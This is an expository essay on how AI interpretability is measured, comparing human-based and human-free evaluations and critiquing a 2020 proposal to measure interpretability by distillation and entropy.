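# Measuring AI interpretability with or without human understanding, and what policymakers should be told

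## What an interpretability measure is, and where people enter it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. The word also names a property of models, which most researchers define by reference to people. *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) builds on that definition. An interpretability measure is a number for how well a model, or some part of it, can be understood or explained. This leaves open who has to do the understanding, and researchers disagree about that.

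Interpretability is a pressing subject because of neural networks. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line, and another programmer can read it. A neural network is instead a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps, and a training procedure adjusts the constants in those steps, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns.

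AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had 62 million parameters, and current language models have billions. Anyone with the model file can read every parameter but will learn almost nothing, because a single parameter has no meaning of its own. Looking at neurons, the small computing elements that the parameters connect, is of limited help. Individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, which makes them harder to label than a neuron that responded only to the word "blue" would be. Good test results don't reveal what a network has learned either. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers flipped a network's answer by changing an image imperceptibly, and others in which networks assigned pictures resembling white noise to object classes with 99.99% confidence.

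In this field, an explanation is a simpler account, given by a researcher or a program, of what a model does. It can be a small model that imitates the large one, a sentence, a picture with the influential regions marked, or a few similar past cases. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes these after-the-fact accounts, which he calls post-hoc, from transparency, where a person understands the mechanism itself. He points out that human decision-makers can offer only post-hoc explanations, because the reasons people give for their choices are unlikely to describe how their brains produced those choices.

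People tend to ask for explanations when a test score leaves out something they care about. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave asthmatic patients a lower risk than others. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatics more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern, and accuracy computed on past records would not have revealed the problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of problem incompleteness. A hospital or a bank cannot write down everything it wants from a system, or test every case in advance, so someone has to look at the reasoning. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where mistakes have minor consequences or long use has validated the system, and sorting mail by postal code is one of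 their examples.

Measuring interpretability means putting a number on it. For years, Doshi-Velez and Kim observe, researchers instead relied on "you'll know it when you see it", which works tolerably for a very small model but fails when comparing two larger ones. It doesn't settle, for example, whether a model that uses few input features is more interpretable than one that classifies by reference to a few typical cases. A regulator choosing between them would need an answer, and so would an engineer trying to build a better one. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

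### Fidelity, plausibility and simulatability

"Quality" here covers at least three properties, which an invented example can help distinguish. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans based on forty facts about each applicant. To explain the network, an analyst fits a short decision tree to its decisions. The tree first refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, then refuses anyone who missed more than two payments last year, and approves the rest.

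Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model really does; many papers call it faithfulness. Where the explanation is itself a model that makes decisions, as the tree is, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the usual score, which is the explanation's accuracy at reproducing the original model's decisions. Write *f* for the network, *g* for the tree and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for a set of applications:

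$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the tree and the network agree and 0 when they do not. If they agree on 920 of 1,000 applications, fidelity is 0.92. The calculation does not include whether the applicants repaid, so a tree can have perfect fidelity to a very bad model.

Agreement on outputs is limited evidence that the tree captures the network's reasoning. Suppose the network really decides by postcode, and people in the refused postcodes happen to carry more debt. The tree would still match most of the decisions while giving the wrong reason for them. Treating 0.92 as a measure of the network's reasoning means assuming that two models that make the same predictions must reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on this assumption, which they do not endorse. Researchers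 with access to a network's internals can test an explanation more directly. In one procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers replace the activity of a component, record how much the network's behaviour changes, and correlate that change with the importance the explanation assigned to the component. No person judges the explanation in either this procedure or the comparison of outputs.

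Plausibility is how reasonable or convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A loan officer who looks at debts and missed payments herself will find the tree convincing, even if the network uses only postcodes. Researchers often quantify plausibility by asking people directly, or by comparing the words that a method highlights in a text with the words that human annotators marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) records. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

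Simulatability is whether a person can work out a model's output by following its procedure or an explanation of it. Lipton's strict version requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He notes that for some models this could mean two things, because the size of the whole model and the length of a single calculation can differ enormously. A decision tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions on every path has over a million end points, more than anyone could survey, but each applicant passes through only twenty questions. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, though human capacity is limited enough that the disagreement might span only a few orders of magnitude.

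On this account, no class of models is inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Zhang and colleagues disagree, which matters for anyone designing a measure. They count a deep decision tree as interpretable even if nobody could run it in their head, and they say the same of the Linux source code, which might overwhelm any single developer. They require only that each piece be expressed in terms a person understands.

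Experimenters usually test the explanation and not the model. They give people an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output, a task that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. Barez and colleagues turn the result into a score by subtracting what people manage without help:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

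Suppose the bank's loan officers correctly predict the network's decision on 60% of the 1,000 applications unaided and on 85% with the tree. The tree's utility is the difference, 0.25. An officer who followed the tree without error would score 92%, the tree's fidelity, so the seven-point shortfall comes from officers misreading the tree or overruling it. Fidelity and utility measure different things, and an analyst can raise one while lowering the other. If the analyst grows the tree until each decision takes sixty questions, fidelity may climb to 0.99 while the officers' score drops.

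### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme for judging explanations, which most papers still cite, sorts evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. The bank would give the tree to its loan officers and count how many wrongly refused applicants they find with it. Ward, in *Interpretability evaluation*, gives the example of radiologists testing software that marks fractures in X-rays. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the comparison to include explanations written by people, since the fair test is whether the machine's explanation helps as much as a colleague's would. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence available, but it is also the most expensive kind because experts' time is scarce. *XALIGN* (2026) has domain experts interpret explanations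 of a model on a real dataset, and describes this exercise as closest to application-grounded evaluation.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Participants need no expertise, so there can be many more of them. They might choose the better of two explanations, carry out forward simulation, or answer a counterfactual question, such as what an applicant would have to change to get the loan. In a recent large-scale example, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants, who had to predict where in a new image a given feature of a vision model would respond, or describe what the feature stood for. The scores placed six vision models on a common scale, so experiments with people can also produce numbers for ranking models.

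Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, with shallower trees scoring better. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the class of model or the property in question helps. They also allow them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

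In practice, few researchers run the human experiments. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Based on its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test fidelity and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. But the gap is too wide for this imprecision to change the conclusion.

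### Three degrees of separation from people

When a paper offers to measure interpretability "without humans", the phrase can mean quite different things.

"Without humans" often means only that no participants take part when the computer produces the score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, score single units of vision networks this way. Their method replaces the participant in an existing psychological experiment, and they support it by showing that it correlates well with human results. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, study a forward simulation test in which a language model replaces the person. The aim is still to find out how useful an explanation is to a user. But the replacement can introduce new errors. Poché and colleagues found that the language model could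 score well by solving the original classification task, with little help from the explanation.

A stricter separation also keeps human data out of the design and tuning. The analyst at the bank might score trees by counting their branches, on the hunch that people follow short trees more easily, without consulting any experiments. That score uses no human data, but it still stands in for how easily a person understands the tree, and a trial with loan officers could show that the hunch was wrong.

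The most radical approach defines interpretability without requiring a person. *TIP* (2017) defines it relative to a target model "which may or may not be a human". *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) defines it by how much one model can learn about another's decisions. In a human-free definition like this, an observer model receives the explanation instead of a person. A trial with loan officers could not refute the resulting number, because it doesn't measure anything about loan officers.

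A definition of interpretability can be mathematical and still depend on a human user. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a fully formal definition in which a function represents the user. A model is interpretable for that user if translating the input into the user's terms and letting the user reason always gives the same answer as letting the model compute and translating its output.

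The dispute is mainly about the definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who regard explainability as fundamentally human-centric, want user studies to complement, not replace, computed metrics such as sparsity and fidelity. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) likewise treats human judgement as essential for validating automated metrics, which presupposes that the metrics are worth having. Most sides welcome a score that is easy to compute and predicts what people would have done. But readers often think such a score is more radical than it is, and a title ending in "Without Humans" makes that mistake easy.

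The word "unbiased" causes a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues want estimates for policymakers to be unbiased in the ordinary sense of free from human prejudice. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased when it equals, on average, the quantity being estimated (the estimand). A program that counts branches has no prejudices, but it may still overstate, on average, how well loan officers can follow a tree.

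If a number is defined without reference to people, does it still measure interpretability, and what could a policymaker learn from it when comparing two models?

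## Arguments for taking human judgement out of the measure

Researchers who want human judgement out of interpretability measures argue that people's reactions are poor evidence about the model, though few deny that people read the explanations. People tend to favour explanations that fit their expectations, and they can't check an explanation against a model they don't understand. Studies of their reactions too easily confirm what the researcher hoped to find. Some systems also do more computation than anyone could follow. Most of these arguments support testing an explanation's fidelity to the model separately, which is a smaller change than defining interpretability without people.

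### Explanations that please their readers

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, divides explanation methods into descriptive and persuasive. A descriptive method produces the most faithful explanation possible in a given format, such as a decision tree. A persuasive method gives up some fidelity to suit the user. Herman counts simplification as persuasion, so shortening a tree to help a reader is persuasive in her sense, even if the motive is honest.

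Her worry is based on studies in which people understood and trusted models better when the models matched their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, a test based on trust or understanding will at some point give a higher score to an explanation that repeats the user's mistake than to one that is faithful to the model. The loan officers convinced by the debt tree would be an example.

Some expectations differ between users, but people may also share traits that affect how they score explanations. Herman calls this "implicit human cognitive bias". Recruiting more participants would not average it away, since they would all have it. She argues that publication makes it worse, because researchers publish the methods that score best, others copy them, and features that appeal to people accumulate without anyone knowing which ones raised the scores. She thinks fields such as machine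 translation can tolerate this better, because success there means matching human performance, whereas an explanation has to match a model. Herman offers all this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

The first of her two remedies is to produce explanations in two steps. The analyst first fits a tree without trying to keep it simple, which might run to a depth of 40 questions, and then removes everything below a depth of 10. Researchers can score the deep tree for fidelity without recruiting anyone. They need human evaluation only for the second step, where the analyst adapts the tree to its readers. If the deep tree matches the network on 97% of applications and the short one on 92%, the bank knows that simplification reduced fidelity by five percentage points. If the analyst had gone straight to a tree the officers liked, nobody would have seen that loss.

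The other remedy is to write the user's attitude into the formula that a program uses to choose the explanation. Herman's example is user conviction, *C*, a number from 0 to 1 for how far people trust their own judgement over the explanation. The added term is

$$C_{\text{user}} \sum_i \left(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\right)^2$$

where *y*_user is the output the user expects for an input and *ŷ*_expl is the output the explanation predicts. If 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal, the sum simply counts disagreements. Suppose one tree disagrees with the network on 80 applications and with the officers on 200, while another disagrees with the network on 120 and with the officers on 100. A program that minimises disagreements with the network plus Herman's term will choose the first tree when conviction is 0, by 80 to 120. At a conviction of 0.5 it will choose the less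 faithful tree, by 170 to 180.

So the term keeps the influence of the officers' beliefs but expresses it as a number that an auditor can inspect or set to zero. Herman concedes that finding out what users expect is expensive and never complete, and that any trait missing from the formula will still bias the result.

Babic and Cohen (2023) make a legal version of the complaint in the *Minnesota Law Review*. They call the algorithms that generate after-the-fact explanations "insincere-by-design" and think they are often of very little value to policymakers. But their alternative is to use interpretable models in the first place, which leaves open how to measure interpretability.

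The trouble with Herman's argument about publication is that it applies to any score researchers compete on, including scores that involve no human judgement. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed this for two common fidelity scores for explanations that highlight words in a text. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are deleted. Sufficiency compares its confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the full text. The researchers wrapped a model in a program that recognised these cut-up texts and returned whatever confidence would score best. On ordinary film reviews the predictions and highlights stayed the same, yet the two scores together rose from an average of 0.14 to 0.78, out of a possible 1. Even random highlights with the wrapper outscored the real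 methods without it.

Herman could still reply that a fidelity score is a claim about the model, which researchers can show to be false, as Hsia and colleagues did. They regard such metrics as first attempts that criticism can improve. A participant's preference for short explanations isn't false in the same way, so researchers can't correct it by examining the model more closely.

It is harder to say where a purely descriptive approach should stop adding detail. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Explaining Explanations* that anyone with access to a neural network can always explain it completely by printing out every operation and parameter. They define completeness as how accurately an explanation describes the system's operation, and consider an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They think it is unethical to win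 trust with a simplified description when users cannot understand its limitations, but they don't reject simplification. They propose judging a method by the full range of explanations it can give, from the simplest to the most complete.

For the bank, this would mean fitting trees of depth 3, 10 and 40 and recording the fidelity of each. If one method's trees are more faithful at every depth, that method is better whatever depth the officers prefer, and we can establish this without human participants. But if one method is more faithful at depth 3 and another at depth 40, the choice between them depends on who will read the tree.

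### Judging what one does not understand

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who already understood how the network decides would not need an explanation, while anyone else has nothing to compare the explanation with, so her opinion can only reflect how plausible she finds it. They conclude that a test of fidelity should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They also exclude answer keys written by people, because these record what the model should have done, and a wrong decision needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one.

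Measuring whether users perform better doesn't solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights give an entirely false account of what the model relied on.

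The same problem affects scores that compare an explanation with what people already know. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that this knowledge is independent of the model. An edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture, can produce a convincing "explanation" of an image classifier without using the classifier at all.

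Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, go further and argue that scoring explanations for plausibility does harm. A common score compares the region of an image that an expert marked as important with the region that the explanation highlights. It divides the area of their overlap by the total area they cover. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 60, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. An explanation method can raise this score by imitating the expert's markings, regardless of which parts of the image the model used. A doctor who sees her own reasoning in the explanation may then accept a wrong diagnosis.

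Requiring fidelity as well would prevent that deception, but Jin and colleagues argue that the only way left to raise the score would be to make the model reason as people do, which might make it less accurate. They also worry about trust, because a plausible reason from a person usually suggests a sound conclusion. If developers make every explanation plausible, including those for wrong answers, users can no longer use plausibility to judge whether an answer is right. They will trust the model too little if they notice this and too much if they don't.

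Jin and colleagues would rather reward explanations for being plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. That measure cannot work alone, because the system with the random punctuation would do very well on it, and they do ask for a separate check that explanations are truthful. They also want to keep human studies, which they call the gold standard for finding out whether an explanation is useful, and would use computed plausibility only as a cheap substitute while developing a method. Some researchers give plausibility a larger role. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, keeps it among the properties an explanation should have, on the grounds that it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

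The best objection to relying on fidelity alone comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a later paper by the same two researchers who made the argument from ignorance. It examines systems in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor makes a decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor used nothing else. But the selector might make the decision itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by selecting commas for one answer and full stops for another. The selection would still count as a faithful explanation, but it would be useless to anyone who read it.

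To see whether this could happen, the researchers trained another model to guess a system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For one system that judged film reviews as positive or negative, the model guessed correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers acknowledge that this shows the information was there, but not that the system's predictor used it. Whether such a code makes the explanation misleading depends on what a reader takes a highlight to mean, so they also require the system's behaviour to match the reader's interpretation.

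This does bring people back, but only to show researchers how they interpret a highlight. Researchers can then test, without asking them, whether the system works that way, so nobody has to judge whether an unfamiliar model's explanation is true. The paper still rejects plausibility as a goal, because someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it.

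### Studies that confirm too easily

Many studies with human participants measure their satisfaction or their performance at a task. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, thinks these measures can mislead when the explanation comes from a separate model with its own logic. Users may be happy with such an explanation, and researchers who designed the study to show that it works will take the result as confirmation. He is most critical where law, ethics or safety is at stake. If an explanation doesn't reflect how a system decides, it cannot show that the system is unbiased, no matter how many users find it helpful. He proposes replacing satisfaction with four other measures, used alone or alongside studies with people.

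*D* is the difference in performance between the opaque model and the best transparent one. Rosenfeld imagines an opaque cancer detector that is 99.5% accurate and a transparent alternative that is 95.5% accurate, which makes *D* 0.04. A hospital that is willing to give up more than four percentage points of accuracy for transparency should choose the transparent model.

*R* is the number of rules in the explanation. Rosenfeld turns it into a deduction from the model's performance score:

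$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \cdot \max(0,\ \text{size} - c)$$

Size is the number of rules, *c* is the number allowed without penalty, and *λ* is the penalty for each further rule. With *c* at 1 and *λ* at 0.005, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02. *F* uses the same formula but counts the input features behind the explanation.

*S* is stability, or how little the explanation changes when the analyst slightly resamples the data. Rosenfeld suggests measuring the similarity between the resulting explanations on a scale from 0 to 1 and deducting *λ*(1 − similarity). One option is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the total number of distinct items across them. If one explanation of the bank's network uses debt, income and missed payments, and the next uses debt, income and postcode, they share two of four features, so the similarity is 0.5.

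Rosenfeld claims that these measures cannot suffer from confirmation bias because they don't depend on the task or on the method that produced the explanation. *D* leaves out users' opinions, but it is a poor substitute for fidelity. He treats a *D* of zero as showing that the two models are equivalent, although it shows only that they are equally accurate. Two models that are each 95% accurate can make mistakes on different cases and so disagree on up to 10% of all cases. In his own scenario, the detector and the radiologists miss different cancers. He also raises the possibility that the detector's errors fall on one ethnic minority, which a comparison of overall accuracy could hide.

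Human judgement also re-enters the measure through the settings of *R* and *F*. Rosenfeld suggests setting the penalties with user studies, and tentatively puts the free allowance at about seven, a figure from psychological research on how much information people can handle at once. He would count a complicated combined feature as one item if the intended user understands it as well as a simple one. These scores are calculated automatically, but they represent human effort, and a study with the wrong participants could set them badly.

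Another answer to Rosenfeld is to run better studies. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) studied belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by what one already believes instead of by its logic. They asked 123 participants to predict which words a model would pick from a passage as the answer to a question. One model was good at the task. The researchers had trained a second model to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Without explanations, participants who saw the second model were answering the question for themselves, giving the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time.

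Both explanation methods in the experiment helped, but which one helped more depended on the model. With the good model, participants predicted 84% of answers using integrated gradients and 79% using plain gradients. With the odd model, where their own beliefs were no use, they predicted 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with plain gradients. Testing only the good model would have made integrated gradients look like the better method. The experiment exposed this bias by adding a control, while still using human participants.

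Rosenfeld could answer that a control only works against a bias the researcher has thought of, and that Herman's shared human traits are worrying because nobody has a list of them. That is a good reason to run a fidelity test alongside the human one, but a weaker reason to drop the participants, because Rosenfeld's measures cannot show whether an explanation changes what people expect from a model, and this experiment did.

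### Systems that do more than a person can follow

Barnett's blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects that Lipton's strict, time-limited test of simulatability excludes any system that outperforms people, because a person who could work through the system's procedure in the time allowed and reach the same decisions would be as good as the system. His example is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program for playing board games tries out many continuations of the game, partly at random, and chooses the move that tends to lead to the best results. Programmers understand this procedure completely, but nobody could match a strong program by doing it in their head.

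Barnett therefore separates decision simulatability from theory simulatability. A system has decision simulatability if a person can step through its procedure and arrive at the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person who has studied the algorithm for a few hours can then carry it out from memory with pen and paper, however long that takes. Tree search has theory simulatability. An ordinary neural network does not, because the person could not memorise its parameters and, without them, would have no idea how it decides.

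He infers too quickly that a model that outperforms people must be impossible for people to simulate. A decision tree with three questions might predict repayment better than experienced loan officers do, and any of them could follow it. Whether a person can simulate a model depends on how much calculation it requires, not on how good its results are. For large networks, this correction makes little practical difference. According to Gilpin and colleagues, ResNet, a popular image classifier, performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 300 years.

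Barnett's alternative removes the time limit but still measures what a person can understand, so the result depends a good deal on who that person is. *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* requires only that a transparency method reveal useful information to developers, not to the general public. An engineer might learn something from a method that a loan officer could not.

One way to make networks easier to learn is to train them to stay close to an algorithm people already understand. Barnett describes a method by Mike Wu and colleagues that approximates a network with a decision tree during training and penalises the network according to the average number of steps the tree takes to reach a prediction. Computing that average requires no human participants, but the method uses trees because people find them easy to follow. A commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* asked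 what happens if something goes wrong in the 10–15% of cases where the network and the tree disagree, and the person who replied had no good answer.

Some models may also be impossible for any person to learn, even with unlimited time. Jin and colleagues consider a model that grades brain tumours by looking at tissue outside the tumour, using a correlation that medicine has not discovered. A doctor would struggle to understand even a faithful explanation, because she doesn't know how the tissue relates to the grade. A more capable observer model might understand it. In that case, a low score on a test with doctors would reflect the state of medicine as much as the model, and the score could rise after a new discovery even though the model had not changed.

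### A fidelity test or a new definition

The arguments from persuasion, ignorance and confirmation all assume that an explanation can be right or wrong about a model, and that people's opinions are a bad way to find out which. A fidelity test without participants addresses that problem. Researchers can still run a second test of whether people can use the explanation, as both Herman and Jin et al. explicitly want, and neither test requires changing what "interpretable" means.

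Fidelity alone could not define interpretability, because a complete list of any network's parameters would get a perfect score. A useful measure also has to limit how large or complicated an explanation may be, and somebody has to justify that limit. If the justification is that people cannot follow anything longer, the definition still depends on human understanding.

A human-free definition must take its limit from something other than human understanding, such as what an observer model can learn from the explanation. The argument from capacity gives some reason to do this, because human tests of some models may mostly measure human limits. But that reason is narrow, and it doesn't obviously apply to a bank's loan model or anything else that officials and customers need to understand for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues want a human-free definition for the broader purpose of helping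 policymakers compare models.

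## The 2020 proposal to measure interpretability by distillation

In a December 2020 preprint, Agarwal and colleagues argue that policymakers in law and medicine need "unbiased computational estimates of interpretability" to choose between models. They also worry that, without such a measure, a network can fail silently and leave its users with no idea how to correct it. They propose measuring how much one model can learn about another's decisions through distillation, in which the first model is trained to reproduce the second's outputs.

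The preprint uses the template of a 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and states that code will be released "upon acceptance". There seems to be no published version, no public code and no later paper that uses or criticises the measure. *Information Science Principles of Machine Learning* (2025) still treats the field as lacking a rigorous mathematical formulation of interpretability, and proposes one.

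### Two radiologists and an alien

The central idea comes from *A Theory of Diagnostic Interpretation in Supervised Classification* (Mukhopadhyay, 2018). Mukhopadhyay, one of the 2020 preprint's four authors, imagines a radiologist explaining a breast cancer diagnosis to a colleague. She can point to a few pixels of irregular calcification and her colleague will understand, because they already agree that the picture shows a breast, where it is and what its parts are. An alien radiologist who knew nothing of human anatomy could learn little from the same pixels. Mukhopadhyay thinks a neural network is in the alien's position.

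He therefore treats interpretation as communication between two models. A program shows an image to a black-box model, *B*, and adjusts a known model, *A*, to give the same diagnosis. (*A* is the observer model.) The interpretability of *B* relative to *A* is the share of the initial uncertainty about *B*'s decisions that this process removes:

$$I_{A \leftarrow B} = \frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{before}}}$$

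*H* stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Barez and colleagues give the usual definition, in which *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible outcome:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

One of Mukhopadhyay's examples uses 4 by 4 pixel images that show one of two diagonals. Adding every version with a single pixel flipped gives 34 images. *A* and *B* initially disagree on four of them, so the uncertainty starts at about 0.52 bits. After *A*'s rule is corrected on those four images, the two models always agree, so the uncertainty is 0 and the interpretability is 1.

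The theory assumes that the two models share levels of abstraction, as the two radiologists do. Mukhopadhyay calls this a strong assumption and concedes that most complex models don't satisfy it. For those he offers a weaker version with a separate confidence figure, the number of images tested divided by the number of possible images. He tried it on a small neural network that judged which of two squares was larger. The observer was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a model that separates two classes with one flat boundary. Across ten trained networks, the score reached 1 by the second round of corrections. But the test covered only 4,068 of 2²⁵⁶ possible images, so the lower bound on confidence was about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷⁴.

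Mukhopadhyay wanted the known model to approximate a radiologist's own decision process, and he suggested studying whether the scores correlate with what radiologists perceive. Agarwal and colleagues dropped the levels of abstraction because, they say, the levels do not properly define a model's entropy. This removed the only part of the theory that tied the observer to a clinician's concepts. They also did not run the study with radiologists that Mukhopadhyay suggested.

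### Counting the decisions a model could make

In the 2020 version, entropy depends on how finely a model divides up its inputs. A cell is a region of the space of possible inputs in which every input receives the same output. The complexity of a model *Q*, written *C*_Q, is its number of cells. Its entropy, *H*_Q, is the number of different ways of assigning the available classes to those cells. With *c* classes, Agarwal and colleagues approximate this as

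$$H_Q = c^{\,C_Q}$$

They then define complete interpretation as a process in which *A* is updated on an unlimited number of *B*'s decisions, until there is nothing more to gain about *B*'s decision boundary, the border between inputs that receive different answers. The uncertainty is *H*_B before the process and max(*H*_B − *H*_A, 0) after it. Substituting these into Mukhopadhyay's ratio gives

$$I_{A \leftarrow B} = \frac{H_B - \max(H_B - H_A,\,0)}{H_B} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{H_A}{H_B}\right)$$

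The bank's decision tree has three end points, two for refusals and one for approvals. If each end point counts as a cell and the network has ten cells, then with two possible decisions the tree's entropy is 2³ = 8 and the network's is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The interpretability of the network relative to the tree is 8/1,024, or about 0.008. The definition also seems to allow merging the two regions of refused applicants, which would halve that figure. The calculation does not use the tree's fidelity of 0.92.

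The formula doesn't support Agarwal and colleagues' claim that a score of 0.9 means *A* can match 90% of *B*'s decision boundary on a particular dataset. A tree with nine cells would score 0.5, and any tree with ten would score 1, whether or not it could put its cells in the right places. A tree that tests one fact at a time cannot exactly reproduce a sloping border between approval and refusal, however long it trains. The researchers acknowledge that their entropy measure ignores the shape of the cells, and they plan to include shape in future work.

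The score also depends heavily on Agarwal and colleagues' choice to count possibilities. Under the standard definition, 1,024 equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If they had used logarithms, the tree would have scored 0.3 instead of 0.008. The gap is larger with ten classes, a black box with 1,001 cells and an observer with 1,000, where the count gives a score of 0.1 and the logarithm gives 0.999. They don't explain why they prefer the count, although a policymaker would draw opposite conclusions from these two scores.

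### Distillation with an observer of any size

Engineers usually distil a large network, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student, to save memory and computing time. Others use distillation to get a model that people can read. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) uses decision trees as students. *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (2021) restricts the student to "human-scale" functions, and suggests that when such a student is less accurate than its teacher, the cause is often something in the teacher that people could not have read. Both papers limit the student to what people can understand.

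Agarwal and colleagues remove that limit. Their observer can be simpler than the black box, about as complex or far more complex, and they say explicitly that a person need not find it easier to understand. This is the sense in which they generalise distillation. (Lopez-Paz (2015) had already used "generalized distillation" for something else in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, which combines distillation with training on extra information.)

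The measure does not use the correct answers to the task. The formula for complete interpretation contains only the two entropies, and in the practical version the observer learns from *B*'s predictions instead of the true labels. If the bank discovered that half its records of who repaid were wrong, the score for its existing network would not change. Mukhopadhyay compares this to a trainee radiologist learning to imitate an expert, since even an inaccurate model can interpret a better one. By contrast, *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), which Agarwal and colleagues consider the closest earlier work, measures how much information from a complex model reduces the observer's own errors.

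Ignoring the labels is sensible if the aim is to describe the model, and ordinary fidelity scores ignore them too. But Agarwal and colleagues also claim to have removed the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They have removed accuracy from the formula, but the two can still be related in practice. Suppose a hospital can diagnose more patients correctly only by using a network with more cells. *H*_B then rises and the score for a fixed observer falls, at least once the black box is more complex than the observer, so the hospital would still have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Mukhopadhyay is more cautious, and writes that the classical trade-off is true "in a limited sense".

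### The guarantees for piecewise-linear networks

Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds on the score for piecewise-linear networks. The most common kind uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear* (2018) converts a piecewise-linear network into a mathematically equivalent set of linear classifiers. For such a network, a cell is a region where the network assigns every input the same class and applies the same linear formula.

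Under this definition, the score can change even when no applicant's decision does. Suppose an engineer adds a neuron to the bank's network that splits one region of refused applicants in two, and the network still refuses everyone in both halves. The network now has eleven cells, its entropy doubles to 2,048, and its score relative to the tree falls by half.

The bounds start from known results on how many cells a network can have. In a network with one layer and two inputs, each neuron draws a line across a plane, and four lines can divide a plane into at most 11 pieces. For *h* neurons and *n*₀ inputs the maximum is

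$$\bar{C} = \sum_{s=0}^{n_0} \binom{h}{s}$$

and the minimum is 1. Raising *c* to the power of these numbers gives the largest and smallest entropies.

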